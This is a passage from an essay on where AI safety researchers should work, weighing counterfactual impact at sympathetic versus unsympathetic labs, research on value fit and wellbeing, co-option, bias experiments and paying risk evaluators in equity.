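Altman said in the New Yorker's investigation, as Tech Brew reported, that his "vibes" were at odds with much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. These statements are compatible, because a chief executive can care about safety and still think that a particular team's approach to it is a poor use of chips.

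Leike's account suggests that the team did badly because the leadership didn't share its priorities. The team may instead have done badly because it was on the losing side of a fight over who should run the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble over compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, which fits the second explanation. But another source said the team had struggled to get compute from the beginning, and the fight can't explain refusals that came before it. Both explanations could be partly right.

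The team's members presumably agreed about the importance of their work. Like Tomas in the earlier example, they met disagreement when they needed something from the people above them. A team that shared the leaders' preference for testing current models might well have got more compute, but it would have spent it on that testing instead of on studying how to control a far more intelligent AI. The case supports the idea that leaders give resources to work they value. It doesn't suggest that a better fit would have made the same project succeed, because a team that fit better would probably have chosen a different project.

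### The argument that misfit helps

The opposing argument starts from the researcher's counterfactual impact:

1. At a lab where many people share her concerns, someone else would probably have made the same proposals.
2. At a lab where few people do, probably nobody would have.
3. The less sympathetic lab would still adopt some of them.
4. Its models are dangerous enough for those adoptions to matter.

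If so, she may achieve more among people who disagree with her.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research defends a version of this argument in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and does little about the danger beyond acknowledging it. Ten of its employees are seriously worried about misalignment, which is when an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They have little influence there, so they can introduce only measures that are inexpensive and easy for everyone else to follow. He writes that "ten is much better than zero" and thinks these employees could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful about it.

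He thinks an eleventh person, or a hundred-and-first, adds much less to a lab that already has plenty. At Anthropic, he says, many people will try to put reasonable safety techniques into practice. He says Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

The alignment researcher Mark Xu applied similar reasoning to two labs in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, written when Google DeepMind had only recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind has many talented people and owns its computers, while Anthropic rents them, so DeepMind could plausibly end up with the most intelligent models, in which case the quality of its safety department will matter a great deal. But the average safety researcher finds Anthropic more pleasant because its safety culture is stronger. Xu concluded that researchers might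 be choosing Anthropic more often than is best for the world. He had heard that many never considered DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence.

If Xu is right, value fit can mislead a researcher choosing between two labs. When she visits them, she will probably enjoy talking to the people who agree with her. She may take that enjoyment as a sign that she would do more good at their lab, when it shows only that she would be happier there.

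### Putting numbers on both arguments

The two arguments are about different parts of the same calculation. The expected value of making a proposal at a lab is roughly:

chance the lab adopts it × chance nobody else would have raised it × harm it prevents

Fit increases the chance of adoption. Misfit increases the chance that nobody else would have raised the point.

Here is an example with invented numbers. At a sympathetic lab, each of a researcher's proposals has a 30% chance of adoption, but there is an 80% chance that someone else would have raised the same point. The chance that a proposal changes what the lab does because of her is 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. At an unsympathetic lab, the corresponding chances are 5% and 10%, which gives 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045. If adoption prevents the same amount of harm at both labs, the sympathetic lab is the better choice for her.

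The advantage is small, and slightly different guesses could reverse it. The unsympathetic lab would be the better choice if it adopted more than about 6.7% of her proposals, because 0.067 × 0.90 is about 0.06. It would also be better if the chance of someone else raising the point at the sympathetic lab were above 85%, or if each adoption prevented over a third more harm at the unsympathetic lab. That last condition is easy to believe of a careless company with very capable models.

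A researcher can't tell before joining a lab whether it will adopt 5% of her proposals or 7%. The calculation is more useful for showing what she would need to find out. She would need to know whether the staff would listen to her and also, though this is easier to forget, who there is already saying the same things.

It also simplifies in ways that favour the unsympathetic lab. It assumes that a proposal is worth nothing if somebody else would have made it, but two people who make the same point may succeed where one would have failed, or get a change made sooner. It leaves out any harm she does by helping the lab build more powerful models, which may be greater at the unsympathetic lab if that lab is more reckless.

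### One person among thousands

One objection to joining an unsympathetic lab is that one person can't do much in a company of thousands. In the discussion below Shlegeris's essay, Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, said that even ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much. He thought there were "approximately zero useful things" they could do without making someone else's work harder, because large software systems have so many constraints. Even getting information from another team means bothering someone.

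They also disagreed about compute. Shlegeris sometimes pictured the ten having 3% of the company's total. Shah started from their share of the staff, which would be 1% in a company with 1,000 researchers, and reduced it to about 0.3% because he thought safety work needs less compute than training new models and the company would value it less. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team, and that an irresponsible company was unlikely to offer more.

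Shah nevertheless thought that people could do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main doubt was whether colleagues would cooperate. He made an exception for monitoring the company's internal use of its own models by checking records after the fact, because this would inconvenience only a few people and the company might find some of the analysis useful for other reasons. A well-chosen group might also do better than a random one, and a defender of the essay agreed that at least some of the ten would need an unusual amount of hustle and political skill. The argument for joining a lab whose staff don't share your values is therefore stronger for some researchers than for others. Someone who can write a good monitoring system but hates asking strangers for favours may have very little effect at an unsympathetic lab.

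The calculation above treated the chance of adoption as a fixed 5%, but it probably depends on how many colleagues agree with her. Her standing with them would matter too. A lone researcher might get almost nothing adopted, whereas a fifth or sixth ally might make a large difference. If so, counting only how few people share her concern is misleading, because the first to arrive may achieve less than those who follow.

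Shlegeris answers that help can come from outside the company. He expects far more people worried about catastrophe to work elsewhere, and thinks they should develop methods that the ten people inside could adopt with little effort. Redwood's research on AI control is partly an attempt to develop such methods. Outsiders can save the ten a lot of research, but they can't attend a meeting about whether to delay a release.

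The history of responsible AI is mildly encouraging, since lone advocates came first and formal jobs came later. The jobs might have appeared without the advocates, though, because Deng and colleagues also found that regulation and company policies had made employees more aware of the issues. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay described a worse possibility, in which the first few dissenters make things harder for everyone after them because the company decides that people worried about misalignment keep causing problems and stops hiring them.

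### Concentrating safety researchers in one lab

If every safety researcher chose the lab where she fitted best, many would end up at the same one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years to join Anthropic in late 2025, publicly listed several ways it could be harmful for one company to absorb so much of the field's talent. People there might start to think alike, and jobs there might carry too much status. Researchers everywhere might become reluctant to criticise Anthropic. Some of the people who joined would be more useful elsewhere, and the whole field would suffer if something went wrong at the company.

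Carlsmith thought these were real concerns but joined Anthropic anyway. He was going to help design the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave, and he thought this opportunity was notably better for him there than at other places. He also saw some benefit in having more colleagues with a similar focus. He wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on the downside of adding to the concentration of such people there.

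His case also shows that a researcher can still disagree with a lab that is generally sympathetic to his views. He felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', but he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than Anthropic's typical employee or leader. He also thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than the company would. Such a researcher has some of the advantages of fit and may still raise points that few of his colleagues would. His counterfactual impact depends more on who else could do his particular job than on how many safety researchers the company employs.

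Several people who replied to Xu thought he had underrated the advantages of concentration. Strong researchers learn from one another and give each other better feedback, so the tenth person in a group may add more than the first. One person who replied guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more compute per researcher than DeepMind did, and argued that DeepMind would be harder to influence because it was much larger and more bureaucratic. Xu had already conceded that safety researchers at DeepMind had to deal with more office politics and might get less research done. He thought this mattered most if a researcher's impact came mainly from the research itself, which he considered possible but not very plausible.

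According to another reply, the answer depends on whether safety at a lab works like an O-ring or like Swiss cheese. The O-rings were rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, and the failure of one destroyed the shuttle. If a lab needs ten different safeguards and any gap is fatal, a researcher who supplies the tenth contributes a great deal, but one who supplies the third achieves nothing while the other seven are missing. It would then make sense to concentrate researchers. In the Swiss cheese model, every safeguard has holes, but each covers some of the holes in the others. The third safeguard at a careless lab would then probably prevent more harm than the eleventh at a careful one, so it would be better to spread researchers across labs.

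One commenter wanted to concentrate effort for a different reason. He had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the cultures of Anthropic and DeepMind, and thought that Anthropic's was not yet good enough but might become so, while DeepMind's was beyond repair. He believed it would be good for the world to have at least one lab that got its culture right, though he found it hard to explain why. Others defended DeepMind. One argued that published alignment research is useful wherever people do it. Another thought that most people overestimated Anthropic's lead on safety, and pointed out that DeepMind's governance team had written more about international coordination. Members of DeepMind's safety teams, who were recruiting, also encouraged readers to apply.

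Many safety researchers enter the field because they worry that a single company's AI could kill or disempower everyone. If it could, having one good lab would not be enough. Even excellent safeguards at Anthropic would protect people from another lab's model only if the other lab copied them, or if Anthropic's example or research changed what that lab did. For that, the other lab would need at least a few people who knew how to use the work and wanted to.

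## How value conflict at work affects wellbeing

A researcher may do more good at a lab where few people share her concerns, but she has to spend her working days among people who disagree with her about what matters. Psychologists have studied how this affects people in ordinary jobs, but have hardly studied it in safety researchers.

### Fit, satisfaction and strain

Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled 172 studies containing 836 effect sizes, each measuring how strongly a type of fit was associated with an outcome. Their analysis covered job attitudes, such as satisfaction, and strain, meaning stress and its symptoms. A smaller 2003 analysis by Verquer, Beehr and Wagner, with 21 effect sizes, covered only job attitudes. The table gives the average correlations from the larger analysis, corrected for imprecise measurement. A dash means the researchers gave no figure.

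| Fit with | Job satisfaction | Commitment to the organisation | Intention to quit | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.35 | −0.27 |
| Job | 0.56 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.28 |
| Team | 0.31 | 0.19 | −0.22 | – |
| Supervisor | 0.44 | 0.09 | – | – |

One study of 13,388 people weakened three of the correlations for fit with the organisation. Without that study, they were 0.50 for satisfaction, 0.65 for commitment and −0.47 for intention to quit. The correlation with overall job performance was 0.07, even lower than the 0.15 that Arthur and colleagues found.

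The link between fit and strain is modest. If both follow a bell curve, about 59% of people who fit their organisation better than the median will have less strain than the median, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This estimate comes from only eight samples, totalling 3,605 people. The correlation was −0.34 when people judged their own fit, though exhaustion may have affected their judgement, and −0.17 in the two samples that compared descriptions of the person and the workplace.

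Fit with the organisation predicted actual departures much less well (−0.14) than it predicted thoughts of leaving. Some of that difference is statistical, because Kristof-Brown and colleagues couldn't correct the turnover figure in the same way. But people also stay in jobs they want to leave. At a lab, unvested equity gives them a reason to stay, and the strain can last for years.

### Why shared values make a job more pleasant

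Edwards and Cable tested four explanations, using their earlier survey of water agencies. The agencies invited 3,649 employees, 997 responded, and the analysis covered 918 of them. Each person rated how important eight things were to them and to their organisation: altruism, relationships, pay, security, authority, prestige, variety and autonomy.

People who share their organisation's values may be more satisfied with their jobs because they communicate more openly with colleagues, can better predict what will happen at work, like their colleagues more, or trust their employer more. Trust meant being willing to be vulnerable to someone's actions because one expects no harm from them. Edwards and Cable estimated how much each of these four factors contributed to this link. Averaged over the eight values, the effects were 0.29 for trust, 0.14 for communication, 0.08 for liking and 0.01 for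 predictability. The order was the same for intention to stay. These figures overlap because open communication also builds trust, and the figures for communication and trust both include that path.

Trust was the best of the four explanations, and predictability explained almost nothing. But agreement alone wasn't enough for high trust. People trusted their employer most when both sides rated a value as important, and less when both rated it as unimportant.

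Edwards and Cable surveyed each participant once and relied on self-reports, so they warn that causation could run in other directions. They measured satisfaction, sense of belonging and intention to stay, but not strain.

If the result carries over to labs, disagreement may bother a researcher less than suspecting that her employer will let her down. The paper suggests that managers could build trust directly by explaining the reasons for decisions and holding regular question-and-answer sessions with senior staff. A lab that explained why it was releasing a model might then be easier to work at, even for a researcher who still opposed the release, whether or not the lab deserved her trust.

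### From disagreement to strain

Moral distress, a term from nursing ethics, is the strain people feel when someone or something stops them from doing what they believe is right. Suppose a researcher wants another month to test a model but has to finish the safety report by Friday. She may feel moral distress if she is sure her managers are wrong to release the model now. If she thinks their case is about as good as hers, she merely disagrees with them. Her strain can count as moral distress even if she is mistaken, because the definition requires only that she believes she is right.

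A researcher may also hide what she thinks. Someone who believes the lab shouldn't train its next model might keep quiet about it at lunch, in planning meetings and at her performance review. This takes effort, and it leaves her unsure whether her colleagues like her or only the person she pretends to be. One item in Edwards and Cable's measure of communication was "having honest discussions with other people in this organization". Someone who hides her views will have fewer honest discussions, which in their model means less trust.

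A safety researcher can become isolated even if she hides nothing. When everyone around her thinks a test result that worries her is unimportant, she has nobody to help her work out whether she has misread it. She may doubt herself when she is right, or trust herself too much because nobody she respects has checked her reasoning.

A fourth source of strain is being expected to prevent harm without the authority to make the decisions that would prevent it. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was short of computing power, was in roughly this position. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews and observations at industry workshops, describes the same problem among ethics workers at technology companies. Colleagues mostly responded well to these workers' goals, but measures that might delay a launch or take too much time were at risk of never being carried out. Without firm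 backing from the company, workers personally bore the risks of pressing for such measures, which was especially damaging to those from marginalised backgrounds.

The closest to direct evidence of moral distress is *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experiences of AI bias. Several people described what the study calls "ethical fatigue", the emotional strain of maintaining a moral commitment in an organisation that undervalues ethical goals or pursues them only for show. The study attributes this strain to tension between people's own standards and their employers' incentives. Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when they had to speak for inclusion in teams where few people were like them.

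The study was not designed to investigate ethical fatigue, so it does not show how common it is. Its participants were worried about bias. Someone who thinks her employer's next model could kill everyone might suffer much more than they did, or might find it easier to put such an abstract danger out of her mind. Other research on AI ethics workers helps little. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines how companies organise this work and leaves the feelings of the people doing it to later studies. No published study seems to measure moral distress among safety researchers at labs.

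### Overwork and fear of AI

A safety researcher can be miserable because she works too much or fears what AI will do, even if she shares her colleagues' values. One way to distinguish overwork, fear of AI and moral distress is to ask what would help. Shorter hours would relieve overwork, even if she opposed every decision the lab made. Moral distress over a release would ease if the lab postponed it, even if she had to work weekends on the extra tests. She would still fear AI if she moved to a university or a nonprofit, since the labs would go on building it without her.

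A researcher's distress can also have more than one cause. If she can't persuade her managers to assign more people to testing, she may do the work of three people herself. Leaving might end her moral distress over the lab's decisions but make her more afraid, because she would no longer know what the lab was doing.

The best available survey doesn't separate these causes. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, described it in a June 2026 interview with Rodriguez (2026) for 80,000 Hours. It covered people working on AI, animal welfare and other issues they considered especially important, and between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The most common problem was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and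 anxiety or worry (54%). About 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of such problems, and 52% said the problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

Julian Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (August 2026) added that 32% reported loneliness or isolation and 29% reported hopelessness or depression. Hazell guessed that people working on AI safety were doing no better than the rest of the sample, and possibly worse, but hadn't checked. People who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. Neither Hazell nor Greenberg reported whether respondents who disagreed with their employers were worse off than those who didn't.

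Readers of Hazell's post disagreed about the cause of the distress. One thought long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain most of it, and that blaming the unusual importance of the work was flattering. He compared the results with those for young academics. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey, though the questions differed. Another reader replied that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar distress suggests that the subject itself contributes. A third noted that many people in AI safety move from one fellowship to the next, often every few months. Permanent lab staff don't have that worry, so the conditions AI safety shares with academia may explain less of their distress.

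*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), an account of a summer at a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports a fair amount of burnout. A senior programme manager suggested to its author that burnout could be high even among people who didn't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes made it hard to stop. One person who already had trouble separating work from private life burned out quickly in the Bay Area, where people discussed AI at lunch, at home and at parties. That person went back towards a more conventional career.

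In this case, being surrounded by people with the same concerns may have made things worse. A lab where everyone shares a researcher's fears could spare her moral distress and still leave her thinking about catastrophe all evening. So shared values don't always protect against strain, and some people may cope better among colleagues who would rather talk about other things.

### Sharma at Anthropic and Saxe at Meta

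In *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), Mrinank Sharma published the letter he had sent to colleagues before his last day on February 9. During his two years at the company, he studied why AI models flatter their users and helped develop and deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He praised his colleagues' kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions, but wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

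Sharma's complaint was about living up to values that he and his colleagues seemed to share, and he didn't say that his colleagues had the wrong ones. The invented case of Ruth, whose colleagues skip tests when a deadline is close, is similar. Liking his colleagues didn't prevent Sharma's conflict, which fits Edwards and Cable's finding that liking explained little.

The letter is weaker evidence of moral distress than some of the coverage implied. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* presented his departure as one of several over ethical concerns and reported the pressures as something he personally felt. He also wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and throughout society, and he named no decision he had opposed or been stopped from changing. He had other reasons to go, including a wish to write and perhaps take a poetry degree. He wrote in a footnote that he had discussed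 the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. So readers can't tell what the pressures were, and he can't fully explain his decision to friends outside the company.

Joshua Saxe worked on the security of AI models at Meta from summer 2022 to February 2026. That May, Saxe (2026) wrote in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* that he loved his time there and also "counted the days between equity vests", the dates on which he received more of his shares. He was proud of his work but embarrassed by incentives to keep people scrolling through short videos.

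Under the heading "Missionlessness", he wrote that he never sensed a shared purpose across Meta. Longstanding employees were often lukewarm about the social value of its products, or scathing in private, and individual ambition motivated people instead. He thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had "a stronger shared center of gravity", though not necessarily smarter people. Sometimes a dozen people at Meta formed a team with its own mission, partly to protect one another from being among the 20% or so the company would push out that year.

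Saxe describes a lack of shared values more than a clash between his values and Meta's. He didn't have to hide his concerns, because he could find colleagues who would debate catastrophic risk with him. Much of the worst strain came from performance ratings. After working 60-hour weeks to start a project, he handed parts of it to others and was left with no clear role. His manager began to signal that he might lose his job, and Saxe cried during a Saturday video meeting while his family waited downstairs. This lasted about two months, until he found a place in Meta's security organisation. He wrote that colleagues also began to avoid people whose ratings were falling, so bad reviews, as well as unpopular opinions, could isolate people at Meta.

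More agreement about AI risk wouldn't have given Saxe a clear role, though a stronger common purpose might have made his colleagues less competitive. Both men wrote about their jobs after leaving, and leaving may have changed how they saw those jobs. Because they chose to write, they may also differ from people who left quietly or stayed.

### Whether discomfort is a sign of good judgement

One objection to giving wellbeing much weight is that a researcher at a reckless lab ought to be uncomfortable. If the lab is about to release a model it hasn't tested properly, a researcher who notices will probably feel worse than one who doesn't. Tech Brew mentions an Anthropic researcher who told the *New Yorker* that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop", and it might be more worrying if someone in his position had no such doubts.

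Comfort is also poor evidence that taking the job was a good decision. A researcher may be comfortable because the lab is careful, but good pay and pleasant company can have the same effect. She may also have gradually adopted her colleagues' views, a danger the next section examines. Her values would then match theirs more closely and she would feel less strain, even if the lab had become no safer.

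Discomfort is also weak evidence of how a lab behaves, because so many people in this field feel it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70% of safety researchers are uncomfortable at labs that behave badly and 50% at labs that behave well. A researcher who thought her lab was equally likely to be either kind should then put the chance that it is behaving badly at about 58% if she is uncomfortable and 38% if she is comfortable. She could learn little from her feelings unless discomfort was far more common at bad labs than at good ones. She would learn more by identifying the decision that troubles her and finding out why the lab made it.

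Even justified distress can do harm. When Rodriguez asked Greenberg how much anxiety would be proportionate to dangers as large as human extinction, Greenberg replied that vigilance prepares the body for drastic action and is unhealthy as a permanent state. He compared people working on these problems to Olympic athletes, who rest because they want to win. A researcher can take a danger seriously without being frightened all day. If the strain makes her worse at her work or drives her out, the lab also loses the help of someone who had noticed the problem.

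## Co-option: how working at a lab can change a researcher's judgement

Co-option is a change in a researcher's judgement or conduct that favours the lab and comes from belonging to it rather than from evidence. For example, a researcher might join a lab she thinks is reckless and, two years later, think it is careful. She may have learned things that outsiders don't know. But she may also have changed her mind because her friends work there and her savings depend on the lab's success, which would be co-option.

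### Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick made the idea of co-option well known in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a corporation that the US government set up in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and develop a poor region of the South. Selznick defined "cooptation" as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964).

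The TVA needed local allies. The encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)* describes how two of its three directors, David Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan, decided that all the TVA's farm programmes would cooperate with the region's land-grant colleges and that Morgan would control the programmes. Local groups made the TVA look more legitimate by taking part in its work. In Selznick's view, they shared more of the responsibility for its power than of the power itself.

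The TVA changed too. Atif Ansar of Oxford University, quoted in Legal History Blog's *Ansar on a Neglected Classic* (2017), reads the book as the story of how outside political pressure thwarted the TVA's ideals. Half a century later, according to *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015), Selznick was still warning against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals.

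When an organisation takes in potential opponents, either side may change the other. The outcome probably depends largely on which side needs the other more. The Tennessee Valley Authority had to accommodate local interests to get anything done, but a lab can usually manage without any one safety researcher.

### Changed beliefs, changed conduct and borrowed credibility

Suppose a lab plans to release a model after two weeks of testing, and a researcher there used to think six weeks was the minimum.

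She may now believe that two weeks is enough, though no new result supports this. Changed beliefs are the hardest form of co-option for her to notice, because she no longer sees anything to complain about.

Alternatively, she may still believe six weeks is right but sign the safety report without objecting. Perhaps she is saving her colleagues' goodwill for a more important dispute. That can be sensible, since people stop listening to someone who objects to everything. But if she finds no dispute important enough in two years, she has acted as she would have if she had stopped caring.

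She may also object loudly and still not get her four extra weeks. The lab may then use her credibility by telling a regulator that a respected safety researcher works on its models. Neither her beliefs nor her conduct has changed, so her case doesn't strictly fit the definition above, but it is close to what Selznick described. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), which builds on his work, treats co-optation as a way for leaders to invite others to share power while keeping it and signalling their own legitimacy.

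Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, accuses the leading labs of using safety work to look serious about safety, which he says helps them recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. One person replied that if a safety researcher turned down a lab job, someone less skilled and less committed would take it, and the lab would look almost as good. Ellen thinks this person is considering only one researcher's decision at a time. He argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would notice that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. An 80,000 Hours staff member disagreed, saying that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some of the organisation's readers.

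How much credibility a researcher lends a lab also depends on who she is. An unknown junior researcher will reassure few regulators, but a well-known critic who joins may reassure many people, whatever she does there.

### How a lab comes to be full of people who agree

A lab can become more uniform without changing anybody's mind. People who dislike its plans may not apply, interviewers may prefer candidates who resemble them, and dissenters may leave sooner than others. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, noted that scholars often supposed cultural similarity mattered to employers but had hardly studied it systematically. In her own study of elite professional service firms, she presents culture as one of the things that sort people into jobs.

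Departures alone can greatly change the mix of views at a lab. In a hypothetical lab of 100 staff, half are worried about catastrophe. Each year 20% of the worried staff leave, compared with 5% of the others, and the lab replaces nobody. After three years about 26 worried people and 43 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50% to about 37%. A worried researcher who stayed might conclude that her colleagues had found good reasons to relax, when in fact many of the people who agreed with her had left.

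In *Matching People and Organizations*, Chatman (1991) studied selection and what happens to people after they are hired. She tracked the early careers of 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and compared their values with those of their firms. Auditors are a reasonable comparison for safety researchers because they work for commercial firms but also owe a duty to outsiders.

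Chatman found some support for three hypotheses. Recruits whose values matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted to it faster. Those who went through the most vigorous socialisation, the process by which an organisation shapes its members' values and behaviour, ended up fitting the firm's values better than the others. Recruits whose values matched most closely were the most satisfied and stayed longest, so selection continues after hiring.

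The second result is the most relevant to co-option, but the study was observational. Recruits who already liked their firm may have taken part more eagerly in its training and social life, in which case the fit would have partly caused the socialisation.

Cable and Parsons (2001), in *Socialization Tactics and Person-Organization Fit*, followed people for two years, from before their job search until 18 months after they graduated from college. Changes in newcomers' values were associated with whether their training followed a set order and timetable. They were also associated with the social side of joining, meaning whether newcomers had experienced colleagues to learn from and whether the firm affirmed their existing identity or tried to strip it away. If labs work similarly, a kind mentor who welcomes a researcher's concerns may change her values more than a hostile manager would, though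 this is a guess.

Time at a firm may do little by itself to make people's values more similar. *Selection-socialization control in auditing firms*, a University of Arizona dissertation, found no evidence that a longer association with a firm made its members' perceived values more similar. This is compatible with Chatman's result if the intensity of socialisation matters more than its length, or if most of the change happens early.

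Ellen thinks a researcher's judgement about safety suffers when they work long hours among people paid in the same way by the same profit-seeking company. He gives the example of a lab researcher who offered to read his outline of the problem of controlling AI but never got round to it, which is better evidence of overwork than of co-option.

People outside labs face social pressure too. Someone at a nonprofit where everyone expects catastrophe has friends who might be dismayed if she became more optimistic. A researcher who moved there from a lab would face pressure in a different direction, but not necessarily less of it.

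### Experiments on private judgement

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that cast doubt on whether people who take a side can say what it wants to hear while privately thinking something else. A researcher who defends her lab in public may therefore judge its models less accurately, even when it matters.

In the first, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them to audit it, and the rest imagined working for an outside investor who was considering putting money into it. Those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, and those working for the investor in 21%.

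That is eight more approvals for every hundred doubtful accounts, from auditors who had no real client and stood to gain nothing. They also had reasons to be wary of bias, since the consent form announced a study of "auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures leaned the same way, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

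The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over an invented company, each advised by an agent. After advising their clients, the agents each wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million.

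Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, even though they had all read the same documents and now had a reason to be accurate.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed fee, others earned more if their client did well, and others could hope for future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee still favoured their clients, even though they gained nothing by it.

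The third experiment, with another 112 people, kept the fee fixed and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. How well the agents knew their clients had no significant effect. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, by an average of $1.4 million against $3.5 million for the others, but this could also have been chance.

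The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated the effect. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. A safety researcher who tries to correct for her own bias will probably not correct enough.

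These results don't show that money and friendship are harmless. Each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of side and condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were a few dollars, whereas a researcher's shares may be worth more than her house. A few minutes of conversation is also very different from four years of lunches with colleagues. The experiments do show that people can come to favour a side privately with hardly any reward for it.

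The agents also had to argue for their clients before they tried to be neutral, but a safety researcher may never have to argue for her lab. She is closer to the auditors in the first experiment, where the effect was smaller. She becomes more like the agents if she recruits for the lab, speaks at its events or defends it to friends who think she shouldn't work there.

### The argument over equity

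In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl (2024) objects that the people who decide whether a lab's models are safe, like nearly all lab staff, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the lab stopped building and releasing models, so evaluators stand to lose a great deal of money if they warn that a model is dangerous. Scholl thinks labs could avoid this conflict of interest simply by paying them in cash.

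Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million of shares in her lab, and cancelling a release would reduce their value by 20%. She would lose $400,000 if the lab followed her recommendation to cancel. If the lab had paid her in cash instead, she would lose nothing directly, though she might still worry about annoying people who could fire her.

A commenter on Scholl's post who had made a similar proposal gave what they considered the best objection to it. An evaluator who loses money by raising an alarm gives her colleagues a reason to believe her. If she is paid like everyone else, they may also see her as one of them and be readier to accept a decision that costs the company a lot. Another commenter replied that a lab should act on an estimate of risk without asking how loyal the estimator is, and that if it can't, its system for managing risk is broken. The first commenter agreed, but didn't expect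 labs to have systems that worked so well. They still favoured cash on balance.

Commenters also disagreed about the expense. One estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost an extra $600 million a year. But few of them evaluate risks, and paying only those few in cash would cost far less. The lab would then have to say who they were, which one commenter thought it should do anyway.

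The argument resumed on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, in November 2025, when Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic and would accept equity. Scholl asked why Carlsmith was comfortable with this, given that he would help design Claude's character and might find that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest, and decided to accept the equity for now and keep the decision under review.

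An Anthropic employee who held equity joined the discussion and admitted to being biased in many ways, by their social circle, a stable and prestigious job, a wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. They thought the value of their shares had a tiny effect by comparison, and guessed that a choice such as whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much influence on how someone thought about such questions. They hardly ever thought about their equity when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money.

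Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The experiments support this reply, since agents who tried to estimate their own bias got it badly wrong. They also give the employee some support, because changing the agents' pay had no clear effect, while assigning them to a side did. The experiments don't settle how a few million dollars affects someone over several years.

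The employee had pledged half of their equity to charity but didn't think this removed the bias. In the example above, an evaluator who pledged half of her $2 million would lose $200,000 if the release were cancelled, and the charities she cared about would lose another $200,000. The employee added that colleagues with similar views would give far larger sums to similar causes. Anyone who wanted those causes funded therefore had a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, even if they held no shares.

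A third person drew the opposite conclusion from the claim that friends matter more than money. They argued that if friends are a large source of bias, a researcher should decline equity and also plan for her friends' influence. This seems right as far as bias is concerned. The case for cash holds even if equity isn't the largest source of bias, because a lab can remove it fairly easily, unlike the influence of friends.

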